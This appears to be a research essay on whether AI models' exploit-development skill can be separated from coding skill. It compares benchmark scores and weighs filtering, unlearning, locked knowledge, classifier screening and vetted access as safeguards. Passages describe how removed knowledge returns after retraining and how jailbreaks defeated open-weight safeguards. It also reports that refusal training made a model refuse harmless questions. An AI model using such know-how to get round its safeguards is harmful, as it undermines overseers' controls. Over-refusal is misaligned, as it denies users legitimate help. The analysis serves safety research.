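The ability to trigger flaws improved about as much as software engineering did, while the ability to exploit them improved much more. The figures are uncertain because there are so few flaws. If Opus 4.8 had exploited one more flaw in Firefox's engine, the 6.4 figure would drop to 4, and with one fewer it would rise to about 14. Both would still exceed the gains on the software tests.

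Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 fit this pattern less well. Their odds of success on the two software tests differed by factors of only 1.1 and 2.0, but Mythos Preview's odds of triggering a V8 flaw were nearly five times GPT-5.5's. V8 is an unusually difficult program, and even triggering its flaws may require some of the specialized knowledge needed to exploit them.

The ability to read code, recognize common flaws and, on most software, produce a crash therefore seems to come with coding skill. The ability to fix flaws very probably does too. Exploit development arrived later. Opus 4.6 was good at long software tasks and at finding flaws in Firefox, but it was poor at developing exploits, particularly against working defenses. A company that wanted a model that could program and review code but not take over machines had something close to it in February 2026.

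The combination of strong coding and weak exploitation may be hard to preserve. Mythos Preview closed much of the gap two months later, and Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to hack. Z.ai narrowed the same gap from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 through further training that included security tasks. A model's next round of training may therefore close the gap, whether its developer intends that or someone else does the training with the published weights.

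## Models trained without hacking tasks

An ideal test of whether programming and hacking ability can be separated would train the same model twice, once with hacking tasks and once without, and keep everything else equal. Hacking tasks here are practice problems whose results a computer can check, such as retrieving a hidden string. If both versions programmed equally well but the one trained without hacking tasks hacked much worse, the developer would have separated the two abilities, at least until somebody trained that version further. If that version hacked almost as well as the other, its ability must have come from something else, such as ordinary coding practice or accounts of attacks in the pretraining text.

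The closest published comparison is between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July 2026, on hacking tasks. Opus 5 programs and finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5, but is clearly worse at exploiting them. The lack of hacking practice looks like the cause, but the two models differ in other ways too.

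### What Anthropic has disclosed

AI developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill at them probably came from general improvements. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, used the same words a month earlier.

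That wording does not rule out security problems that entered the training by accident, for instance among ordinary bug fixes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* goes further, reporting that Anthropic presents the model's weaker exploitation as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive tasks. To avoid such tasks reliably, a developer would have to search its coding tasks for vulnerabilities and remove any it found. The card's account of training mentions data cleaning and filtering only in general terms.

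Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. The company tried to selectively reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 contain no comparable statement in their accounts of training or their chapters on hacking.

The table lists these statements alongside two measures of exploit development. In the Firefox test, the model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found in the browser's JavaScript engine and must turn one into a working exploit. The test leaves out the browser's other defenses. The ExploitBench column gives the average number of capabilities, out of 16, that a model gained per try when the test program prompted it to continue.

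| Model | Anthropic's statement about training | Firefox tries with a working exploit | ExploitBench capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not explicitly trained to hack | 70.8% | 9.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | Tried to reduce the ability selectively | 1.2% | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | None in those chapters | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| Mythos 5 | None in those chapters | 88.4% | 10.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | Not deliberately trained on such tasks | 0% | 4.2 |
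| Opus 5 | Not deliberately trained on such tasks | 52.4% | 10.1 |

The statements don't predict the scores well. Anthropic makes the same statement about Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 built no working Firefox exploits in 250 tries, while Opus 5 built 131. Deliberate practice in hacking probably doesn't explain the difference. Opus 5 is a much stronger model in general, and that seems to have been enough to account for the gap.

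Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts at this one test. By July, a model that the company had not deliberately trained to hack produced one in more than half of its attempts.

### How much of the gap Opus 5 closed

Opus 5 is an upgrade of Opus 4.8, so a natural question is how far it moved from that model's level toward Mythos 5's. The share of the gap closed is

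(Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

A share of 100% means that Opus 5 caught up. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 (as Fable 5) | 93% |
| DeepSWE (software) | 59.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 (as Fable 5) | 92% |
| FrontierCode (software) | 46.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 (as Fable 5) | 99% |
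| ProgramBench (software) | 90 | 93 | 93 | 100% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash (discovery) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 99% |
| ExploitBench (exploits) | 40 | 70 | 78 | 79% |
| Firefox, working exploit (exploits) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench (whole attacks) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 41% |

Opus 5 nearly caught up on all four software tests and on discovery, but not on the other three hacking tests. The order of the hacking tests is the same on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure), where the shares are 98%, 75%, 56% and 45%.

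Three of the software scores come from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and may understate Mythos 5's skill. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5's safeguard classifiers pass flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which can lower its score even on harmless work. On FrontierBench, a set of science and engineering tasks done at the command line, the classifiers flagged 42% of requests, so Opus 5's lead of 43.3 to 33.8 is weak evidence that it is more skilled than Mythos 5. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5 itself, which tied with Opus 5.

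Mythos 5 did better on one other engineering task, passing 85.3% of the complex tests for a new compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Opus 5 passed 80.9%. So the two models are close in software engineering, but not identical.

Opus 4.8's reported success rate at finding flaws is doubtful. The OSS-Fuzz test gives the model a fully patched open source program and a place to feed in inputs, with no hint about where a flaw might be. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 report a 38.5% success rate for Opus 4.8, but the cards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 report 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one pair of cards probably lists the failure rate as the success rate.

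The higher figure for Opus 4.8, 61.5%, is more plausible. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5 was slightly less capable at this than Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5 caused a crash on 54.5% of targets, so the lower figure would make that statement wrong. With the higher figure, Opus 5 gained 18 points over Opus 4.8 instead of 41. It still closed 97% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, finishing within a point of Mythos 5.

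### Where Opus 5 got stuck

The two models differ in their partial scores on the Firefox test. An attempt earns half credit if the model gains control of a register, a small store of data that the processor uses directly. This goes well beyond causing a crash but falls short of running one's own code.

| Model | Register control or better, of 250 tries | Working exploit | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
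| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 5 got that far almost as often as Mythos 5, then failed to finish in four tries out of ten. Anthropic takes the partial scores as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. But the test supplies the crashes, so the scores are better evidence about the early part of exploitation. The evidence about discovery comes from OSS-Fuzz, where the models had to find the flaws themselves.

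Part of the Firefox task is choosing which crash to build on. The 250 tries start from 50 groups of crashes, and a model may survey the available crashes and pick the most promising one. Mythos 5's 221 successes therefore don't mean that it could exploit more than 40 different flaws. Some of its lead may come from better judgment about which flaw is worth pursuing, a skill that good debuggers also have.

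OSS-Fuzz also has higher grades, and the top one requires taking control of what the program does next. Of about 830 targets, Opus 4.8 reached the top grade on none, Opus 5 on 4, and Mythos 5 on 13. These counts are small. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good, chance would split their 17 successes at least this unevenly about one time in 20.

On ExploitBench, each model had 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, half of them with reminders to continue. Opus 4.8 achieved arbitrary code execution in 2 attempts, Opus 5 in 99, and Mythos 5 in 132. Anthropic made Opus 5 a better general model without deliberately giving it hacking practice. For judging whether hacking ability can be separated from general skill, the roughly fiftyfold rise from Opus 4.8 matters more than the gap with Mythos 5.

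Opus 5, a general model trained without hacking tasks, also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the same measure of ExploitBench, averaging 10.1 capabilities to Mythos Preview's 9.9. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview less than four months earlier because of its skill at exploitation.

### Attacks on whole networks

Opus 5 closed the smallest share of the gap to Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of private scenarios that the security company Irregular built from real incidents. The scenarios include simulated employees and defenders who respond, and an attacker has to choose between branching routes and recover from mistakes. Anthropic used nine of them. Opus 5 solved 33.7%, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5.

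AISI got a different result when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on its own cyber ranges. According to Anthropic's card, AISI judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly secured networks from the inside. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 tries. Anthropic had earlier reported 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. Ten tries each are too few to show that Opus 5 was better, but they give no sign that it was worse.

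A harder version called Doing Life adds antivirus software and other basic protections. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. Opus 5 did not finish a third range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has finished it, in 3 of 10 tries.

The two sets of results are compatible if they measure different things. AISI's ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors, reused passwords and a planted route through the network, with no active defenders. An attacker needs patience and good administration skills more than new exploits, and a strong coding agent has both. CyScenarioBench penalizes wrong choices more heavily and has defenders who react. It may also reward stealth, the skill that ordinary programming teaches least.

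The weakly defended network was the one target on which Opus 5 showed no measurable loss of ability, and such networks are common targets. This matters for a developer who hopes that leaving hacking tasks out of training will make a model safe.

### Other explanations for the gap

Opus 5's lack of hacking practice may not explain the whole difference in exploits between it and Mythos 5. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the card, attributes the model's weakness on the most worrying tasks partly to the training that Anthropic avoided. That may be right, but there are several other possible explanations.

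The most obvious alternative explanation is size. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, and although price is only a rough guide, Mythos 5 is probably the larger model. A larger model can hold more of the specialized knowledge that exploit development requires. If size is the cause, Opus 5 should trail in other specialized fields too. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work, Opus 4.8 scored 57.4, Opus 5 59.8 and Mythos 5 66.0. Opus 5 closed only 28% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, less than on any of the hacking tests, and training without hacking tasks is unlikely to explain a deficit in medicine.

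Other results are evidence against size as the explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Opus 5 scored 56.3 and Fable 5 scored 56.5 without tools, compared with 49.8 for Opus 4.8. A general lack of knowledge would presumably have lowered scores on this test. Size is still a possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train either Opus 5 or Mythos Preview to hack, yet Mythos Preview built working Firefox exploits in 70.8% of tries, 18 points more than Opus 5. If what Anthropic says about both models is accurate, a lack of hacking practice can't explain those 18 points, which are about half of the 36-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 had no hacking tasks in its training either, a lack of practice explains none of the gap.

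The lead has lasted into the next generation. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every hacking test, including the Firefox test and ExploitBench. The card's summary does not mention hacking tasks in training, whereas the summary for Opus 5 does. Anthropic may mention the point only where it is true, or it may see more reason to mention it for a model that it sells widely with looser restrictions.

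Errors that add up over many steps could also explain the gap, and could explain part of Mythos Preview's earlier lead. If a working Firefox exploit took 20 equally difficult steps, Opus 4.8's success rate would correspond to getting each step right 88.6% of the time, compared with 96.8% for Opus 5 and 99.4% for Mythos 5. Real steps are not equally difficult, and the models differ mostly near the end. Still, the 2.6-point difference per step between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 might not show up in coding benchmarks, where a model can rerun tests and fix what it missed.

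Willingness may also be a factor. Anthropic ran these tests with its external safeguards off, but training can still make a model reluctant, and Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the company's behavioral tests. It may therefore have given up on some of the tasks it failed. Results on ExploitBench suggest that this effect is small. Reminders to keep going raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 capabilities and Mythos 5's from 10.44 to 10.75, which narrowed the gap between the two models by only about a quarter.

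### What "cyber tasks" leaves out

The more basic problem is that Anthropic doesn't define the tasks it left out. If it excluded capture-the-flag tasks and exploit building but kept repairs of memory errors as normal software engineering, Opus 5 would have practiced finding a missing length check, reproducing the crash and writing the fix. Its skill at finding vulnerabilities would then be unsurprising. If Anthropic excluded those repairs too, the same skill would be strong evidence of transfer from general coding.

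Excluding hacking tasks also doesn't remove writing about hacking from the training data. Opus 5 learned from public internet text, which includes decades of explanations of how people broke into computer systems. Anthropic also used synthetic data written by other models, and if some of those were good at hacking, Opus 5 could have learned useful methods from their output without anyone assigning a hacking task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer could separate hacking ability from software engineering skill by filtering the training data.

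Opus 5's training data may also have included some of the test material. The data runs to May 2026, and Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws by April, so it could contain public descriptions of them. If so, the model's exploit scores would overstate its general skill. Leaked answers are much less of a concern with CyScenarioBench, because it is private and newly written. Opus 5 improved least on that test.

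Almost all the numbers come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. The company has a commercial interest in showing that Opus 5 is less dangerous than Mythos 5, since it offers Opus 5 for general use and restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners. It also has a competing interest in showing that its models are good, and there is no particular sign that it shaded the results. But an outside check would probably have caught the mix-up over Opus 4.8's discovery rate, which appears in two cards and not in the two published between them. The one independent result, from AISI, showed no clear gap.

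Despite these problems, the evidence weighs heavily against the view that models hack well only because developers teach them to. It would take a very large amount of accidental hacking practice to explain 99 complete exploits for Chrome's engine. AISI drew a similar lesson from another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of better autonomy and programming. AISI bases this on how finished models behave, which can't show what OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on, so its view is more an informed opinion than a separate confirmation.

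Anthropic left hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training, yet the model can still take over small networks and exploit a modern browser engine. This does not establish that coding skill and hacking ability are inseparable, because leaving out hacking tasks is a much weaker intervention than trying to train a model that can't hack. With more effort, it may still be possible to train a model that is unusually bad at exploitation for its coding skill.

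### A coding upgrade that made one hacking score worse

Sonnet 5 only partly fits the pattern of coding and hacking skill rising together. Anthropic reports clear gains in coding over Sonnet 4.6, so hacking scores should have risen too, and three of them did.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 31.6% | 54.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24% | 31% |
| Firefox, register control or better | 8.8% | 13.2% |
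| CyberGym, known flaw reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% |

The drop on CyberGym, about 190 fewer flaws out of 1,507, is too large to be chance. Sonnet 5 also caused fewer crashes of any kind. These results are strange because CyberGym describes the flaw to the model, which should make it the easier test.

Sonnet 5's weaker result on CyberGym more likely came from how it approached the test, perhaps by stopping too early or misreading vague descriptions, than from a lost ability to trigger flaws, which should have hurt it on both tests. Opus 4.7 similarly tended to decide too soon that a flaw was impossible to exploit. Such habits can make a model seem to have coding skill without the matching hacking skill, so a developer trying to separate the two should check several tests before concluding that it has succeeded.

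### Adding hacking tasks

Other developers have deliberately trained models to hack. The gain from this training shows how much hacking ability ordinary training leaves undeveloped, because hacking tasks would add very little if coding practice already taught a model everything it needed.

Training on hacking tasks improves hacking ability a good deal, at least for small models. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training raised three open-weight models' scores by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on capture-the-flag tasks. Both tests resemble the training material, so the gains may overstate what the models could do against real systems. They still show that the starting models could write code and follow long tasks but did not make full use of either skill in security work.

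This is compatible with Opus 5's results if we account for model strength. Without deliberate practice on hacking tasks, Opus 5 came within a point of Mythos 5 at causing crashes, so practice could hardly have improved its ability to find vulnerabilities relative to Mythos 5. A small model has more to gain from practice at finding them. Practice seems to teach weaker models some of what stronger ones learn from general training, and the stage of an attack where it matters most probably moves later as models improve. For the strongest models in mid-2026, that stage was finishing an exploit.

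It is harder to tell whether training on hacking tasks also improves coding. There is good reason to expect some benefit, since an exploit is a program that has to work under awkward conditions, and building one takes a lot of debugging. But training on a narrow set of tasks can make a model worse at others. The Feyospace training doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of hacking tasks, because about 17% of its 164,269 examples were ordinary coding tasks, which could explain even a clear improvement in coding. The same problem affects GLM-5.3, whose further training mixed coding and security tasks and raised its scores on both.

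A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a model on the security examples alone and another on an equal number of coding examples, then test both copies on security and coding. The two abilities would be very hard to separate if each copy improved about as much on the other's subject as on its own. If each improved mainly on its own subject, developers could choose how much hacking ability to build in.

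Developers already have a reason to build hacking ability into their models, since security teams will pay for a model that raises fewer false alarms. Leaving hacking tasks out of training may also limit this ability less than it seems to, if the next general upgrade brings much of it anyway, as the upgrade from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 did.

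## Attempts to remove hacking skill or block its use

Besides the mild measure of leaving hacking tasks out of training, a developer can try to remove hacking skill from the model, or leave the skill in and control who can use it. Researchers have tested removal mostly on biology and medicine. The companies with the strongest coding models rely mainly on controlling who can use the skill.

### Filtering the training text

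In pretraining data filtering, the developer decides what the model should not know and collects examples of such text. A small classifier or a list of keywords then scores every document in the training data. The developer discards documents that score above some threshold, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on both the removed subject and everything else. To imitate somebody who wants the knowledge back, the developer then trains the model briefly on the missing material and tests it on the removed subject again.

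Biology is the best case for this method. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and left text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about that subject and lost no notable general knowledge. Further training on 300 million tokens of the omitted kind of text raised their scores, but they still scored well below the unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford got a similarly clean result when they filtered out medical text.

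The nearest equivalent for hacking comes from Roland and colleagues, whose experiments included a cybersecurity subject. They trained models of 800 million parameters on general text, about 83% of it web pages and 15% code. The cybersecurity text was a separate set of 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, which they could include or leave out. They measured the damage with a compute ratio:

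compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to predict the text as well as the filtered model) / (all of the ordinary model's training steps)

Filtering barely reduced the models' ability to predict general text. They averaged 0.99, meaning they predicted it as well as an ordinary model that had completed 99% of its training.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Code was a small part of the general text, so the average could hide some damage to coding. The models were also tested only on predicting text, not on fixing bugs or breaking into systems. The removed papers are an odd stand-in for hacking. Roland and colleagues illustrate what a model loses without them with a sentence defining the success rate of attacks that make a machine learning model misclassify its input, which wouldn't help someone rob an online shop. Nobody screened the code for working exploits, so some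 probably stayed in. The experiment shows that a model can still predict ordinary text without security papers, but not that hacking can be separated from programming.

Filtering also needs good labels. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training text by subject and treated the rest as harmless. The filtered model then reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects the filter was meant to remove. Hacking would be especially hard to label because large code collections contain huge numbers of bug fixes, and some remove a vulnerability without mentioning it. A filter that caught all of those would also remove a lot of ordinary debugging.

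Roland and colleagues' own method works better when labels are missing. It adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text labeled as security always updates the security module, but updates the shared part of the network only about half the time. Unlabeled text updates everything, but once a module has specialized, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabeled text on its subject. The developer can switch the module off for the general public and on for approved customers. With half the labels missing, this method brought the ratio on the unwanted subjects down to 0.60. It also needs only one training run to serve five kinds of customer, while filtering needs five.

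### Unlearning, and how the knowledge returns

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it takes much less compute than training a new one. The developer collects text on the unwanted subject and text on other subjects, then adjusts the model to do badly on the first set and as well as before on the second.

WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024 on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, became the usual test of this. Its makers also proposed an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads unwanted text. RMU adjusts the model to minimize

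‖h(unwanted text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

where h is the activity in one layer of the model being changed, h₀ is the activity in the original model, u is a random direction, c is how far to push, and α is how strongly to protect everything else. The left half replaces meaningful activity with noise, and the right half keeps the rest of the model as it was.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped by only about one point. This was a promising result for 2024. But WMDP tests whether a model recognizes correct answers, and the published version leaves out operationally sensitive material. A model that does poorly on it might still be able to exploit a flaw in a program it can run and inspect.

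Later work found a more serious problem. Roland and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a few examples quickly restored the knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. They also ran a small-scale test on children's stories, in which the "dangerous" subjects were themes such as alien encounters. They gave every model brief training on the removed themes, and the knowledge came back in models that had been unlearned with MaxEnt, a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

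| Method | Compute ratio on removed themes | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Brief retraining brought the unlearned model almost back to normal. It also undid most of the unlearning in the larger models, where the removed subjects included cybersecurity. Filtering held up better because the filtered model had never learned the material. Even so, Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore a filtered model too.

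Unlearning may still help a company that keeps its model's weights private, since customers can't retrain the model without the company's help. Unlearning offers little protection for a model that anyone can download.

### Locking the knowledge instead of deleting it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that making a model ignorant is the wrong goal. Their method, token inoculation, puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during continued pretraining. The model then practices answering hazardous questions when the marker is present and refusing the same questions when it is absent. Only the company running the model can supply the marker, so ordinary users get refusals.

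They compared this with unlearning and ordinary refusal training on a 14-billion-parameter model. The right-hand column gives the average score on MMLU questions about biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology.

| Method | Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
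| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusal training suppressed the most hazardous answers, but the model also began refusing many harmless questions. Token inoculation did better than RMU on both counts, but it did not remove the hazardous knowledge. When given the marker, the model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions, about as many as the original model.

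In a cybersecurity version of the experiment, token inoculation again gave a better balance than the other methods. Lee and colleagues used quiz questions on computer security and computer science to check what the model retained, so the result doesn't show whether it could still program.

The setup of that version is more informative than its result. To decide which sentences were hazardous, they first sorted security texts using a list of "practical" terms. The list includes names of exploit tools, but also `printf`, `strcpy`, `malloc`, common processor instructions and a standard debugger. The short function `greet` alone uses two of those terms. They used the terms only to build a scale of how hazardous a sentence is, so a single match was not enough to classify a sentence as hazardous. Still, a C programming course seems unlikely to score low on that scale.

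Lee and colleagues also had to add thousands of harmless security documents and questions to keep the model from refusing too much. The biology version needed nothing comparable. They explain that "benign security knowledge lies closer to the hazardous content", which is one of the most direct statements in this research that the two are entangled.

Another of their findings counts against removal. When they varied how accurately the model learned the hazardous biology answers, models that knew more of them were better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). If this also holds for hacking, a model that knows little about attacks will be worse at telling an attack from a bug fix. Developers who remove only some of the knowledge could end up with a model that refuses more honest programmers.

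### Could a good programmer work it out anyway?

Critics of filtering object that a capable model can reconstruct information left out of its training data. General physics and chemistry cover much of how a bomb works, and the model would fill the gaps with the same reasoning that makes it useful. Preventing this would then damage the model's general ability.

The objection is stronger for hacking than for biology. Somebody had to discover what makes a biological virus spread faster by experimenting in a laboratory, and reading can't replace those experiments. A coding agent can run its own experiments on software. It can discover buffer overflows without a tutorial, as the first people to find them did, by running `greet` with longer and longer names, looking at the memory in a debugger, and noticing that the extra bytes overwrite the address where the program resumes.

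Hacking tasks also tend to supply much of the information a model needs, usually the source code and sometimes a patch that shows where the flaw was. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using hazardous knowledge it is given. This limitation routinely affects hacking tasks, but affects biology questions only in special cases.

Filtering may still help, because a model that had to reinvent the techniques for defeating memory protections would at least be slower, and it might fail. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, the gap between filtered and ordinary models in predicting specialist text widened as models grew. One might expect it to shrink if stronger models could reconstruct whatever a filter had removed. But a model can be bad at predicting a security paper's vocabulary and still be able to work out an attack by trial and error.

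Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wants someone to test how far offensive knowledge can be filtered out without harming ordinary software engineering. O'Brien grants that this may well be difficult, but says that biology had looked difficult too, and thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

No published study appears to have removed hacking skill from a model and then measured how much worse it programs. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) uses a similar method. It describes an unlearning task built from 1,916 examples of insecure code in eight programming languages, and uses HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, to check for damage to general coding. But the task targets the habit of writing vulnerable code. A model that has lost this habit writes safer code, but may be just as good at attacking code that other people wrote. Anthropic tried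 to selectively reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability, but the effect on its programming can't be measured without an otherwise identical model, trained normally, for comparison.

Cost is probably one reason for the gap. Researchers outside the big companies can afford to train models of a few billion parameters from scratch, but models that small have little skill at either serious engineering or exploits, so there is little to separate. Trying unlearning on a strong open-weight model would be a much cheaper start. If its coding scores fell along with its exploit scores whichever method researchers tried, that would be good evidence that the skills are inseparable. A drop in exploit scores alone that lasted after retraining would cast serious doubt on that thesis.

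### Screening requests

Without a tested way to remove the skill, companies have turned to safeguard classifiers, which are separate systems that screen a model's traffic. Anthropic described its version when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competing one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. The cybersecurity classifiers cover exploits and the rest of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network.

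Screening of this kind often has two stages, to save money. A fast, cheap check examines every request, and a slower, more accurate one examines only those the fast check flags. In a hypothetical example, a million requests include 100 attacks. The fast check flags 95 of the attacks and 5% of the harmless requests, or about 50,000. The slower check then clears 98% of those harmless requests and still catches 90 of the attacks. It examines only a twentieth of the traffic, and both checks are quite accurate. But because attacks are so rare, the system blocks about 1,000 harmless requests along with the 90 attacks.

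The real numbers could easily be worse for coding models. The harmless requests that reach the careful check are the ones that most resemble attacks, and in programming the resemblance can be almost perfect. A programmer who fixes `greet` and asks for a test with a 16-letter name is asking for a proof of concept. Anthropic says some tasks in one of its tests of offensive use are as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Ransomware and sensible backup programs both do this. The difference is who owns the server, which the classifier usually can't determine.

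Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions and admits that some of these are false alarms. The figure covers all three kinds of request, so the share for cybersecurity alone is lower. But it is an average across all users, including people who analyze spreadsheets, and programmers working on memory management or network tools probably trigger the classifiers far more often. Consistent with this, the classifiers flagged 42% of requests on FrontierBench, although none of the tasks was an attack. Some of those flags may have come from the biology and chemistry rules, because the tasks include science.

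The screening seems to work well against straightforward misuse. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when a plain block replaced the fallback, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around the safeguards. An outside partner found that it complied with none of a set of harmful single requests. More than 1,000 hours of paid outside attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating the safeguards. However, AISI made progress toward one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time, and it keeps records of all traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose.

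The fallback makes clever use of the gap between coding skill and exploitation skill. Opus 4.8 is a strong programmer that rarely completes an exploit, so an honest user whose request triggers a false alarm still gets useful help, while an attacker gets a much less capable assistant. This depends on having such a model, and Opus 5, which is far better at exploits, would be a considerably worse fallback. If the two skills keep converging, a developer will eventually have to choose between a fallback that programs noticeably worse and one that is good at hacking.

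In July 2026 Anthropic changed its safeguards to let users look for flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs. The rule makes sense as a guess about who owns the program. People who maintain a program normally have its source code, while somebody who has only the compiled version is more likely to be studying another company's product. The rule also allows ordinary code review, which a general ban on finding vulnerabilities would prevent.

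The rule doesn't stop all attackers, though, because the source code of Linux, Firefox and thousands of other projects is public. It also stops some defenders, such as a hospital's security team that wants to check a device whose manufacturer never shared the code. These cases differ in the user's purpose, and the distinction between source code and compiled code is only a rough proxy for that.

### Checking the user instead of the request

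In trusted-access programs, AI companies judge a customer's purpose by who the customer is. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, to the partners in Project Glasswing, and planned a program through which other security organizations could apply. Selected biology researchers were to get another version, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. Each group gets different abilities from the same set of weights. Roland and colleagues wanted to achieve this with removable modules, whereas Anthropic's versions all contain every ability and differ only in their safeguards.

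OpenAI has taken a similar approach, with separate models for security work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the company had just made one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both companies require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploits.

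Registration avoids many false alarms, since vetted penetration testers no longer have to get their requests past a classifier. But vetting favors organizations large enough to be known. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the strongest model as much as a bank does, and will have a harder time getting it.

### GLM-5.3 and the open alternative

Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had objected to restricted models. The company argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open source developers and small security teams, and presented GLM-5.3 as the alternative to Mythos.

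On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported, and it gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, security teaching and authorized testing. Z.ai released the weights publicly on 28 August, according to the German news report *GLM-5.3*.

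After that, most of the protection depended on whoever was running the model. Screening and monitoring run outside the model, so Z.ai can guarantee them only on its own computers. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

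Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in the outcome of this comparison. However, CAISI independently reached a similar result for the previous model, finding that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop exploits.

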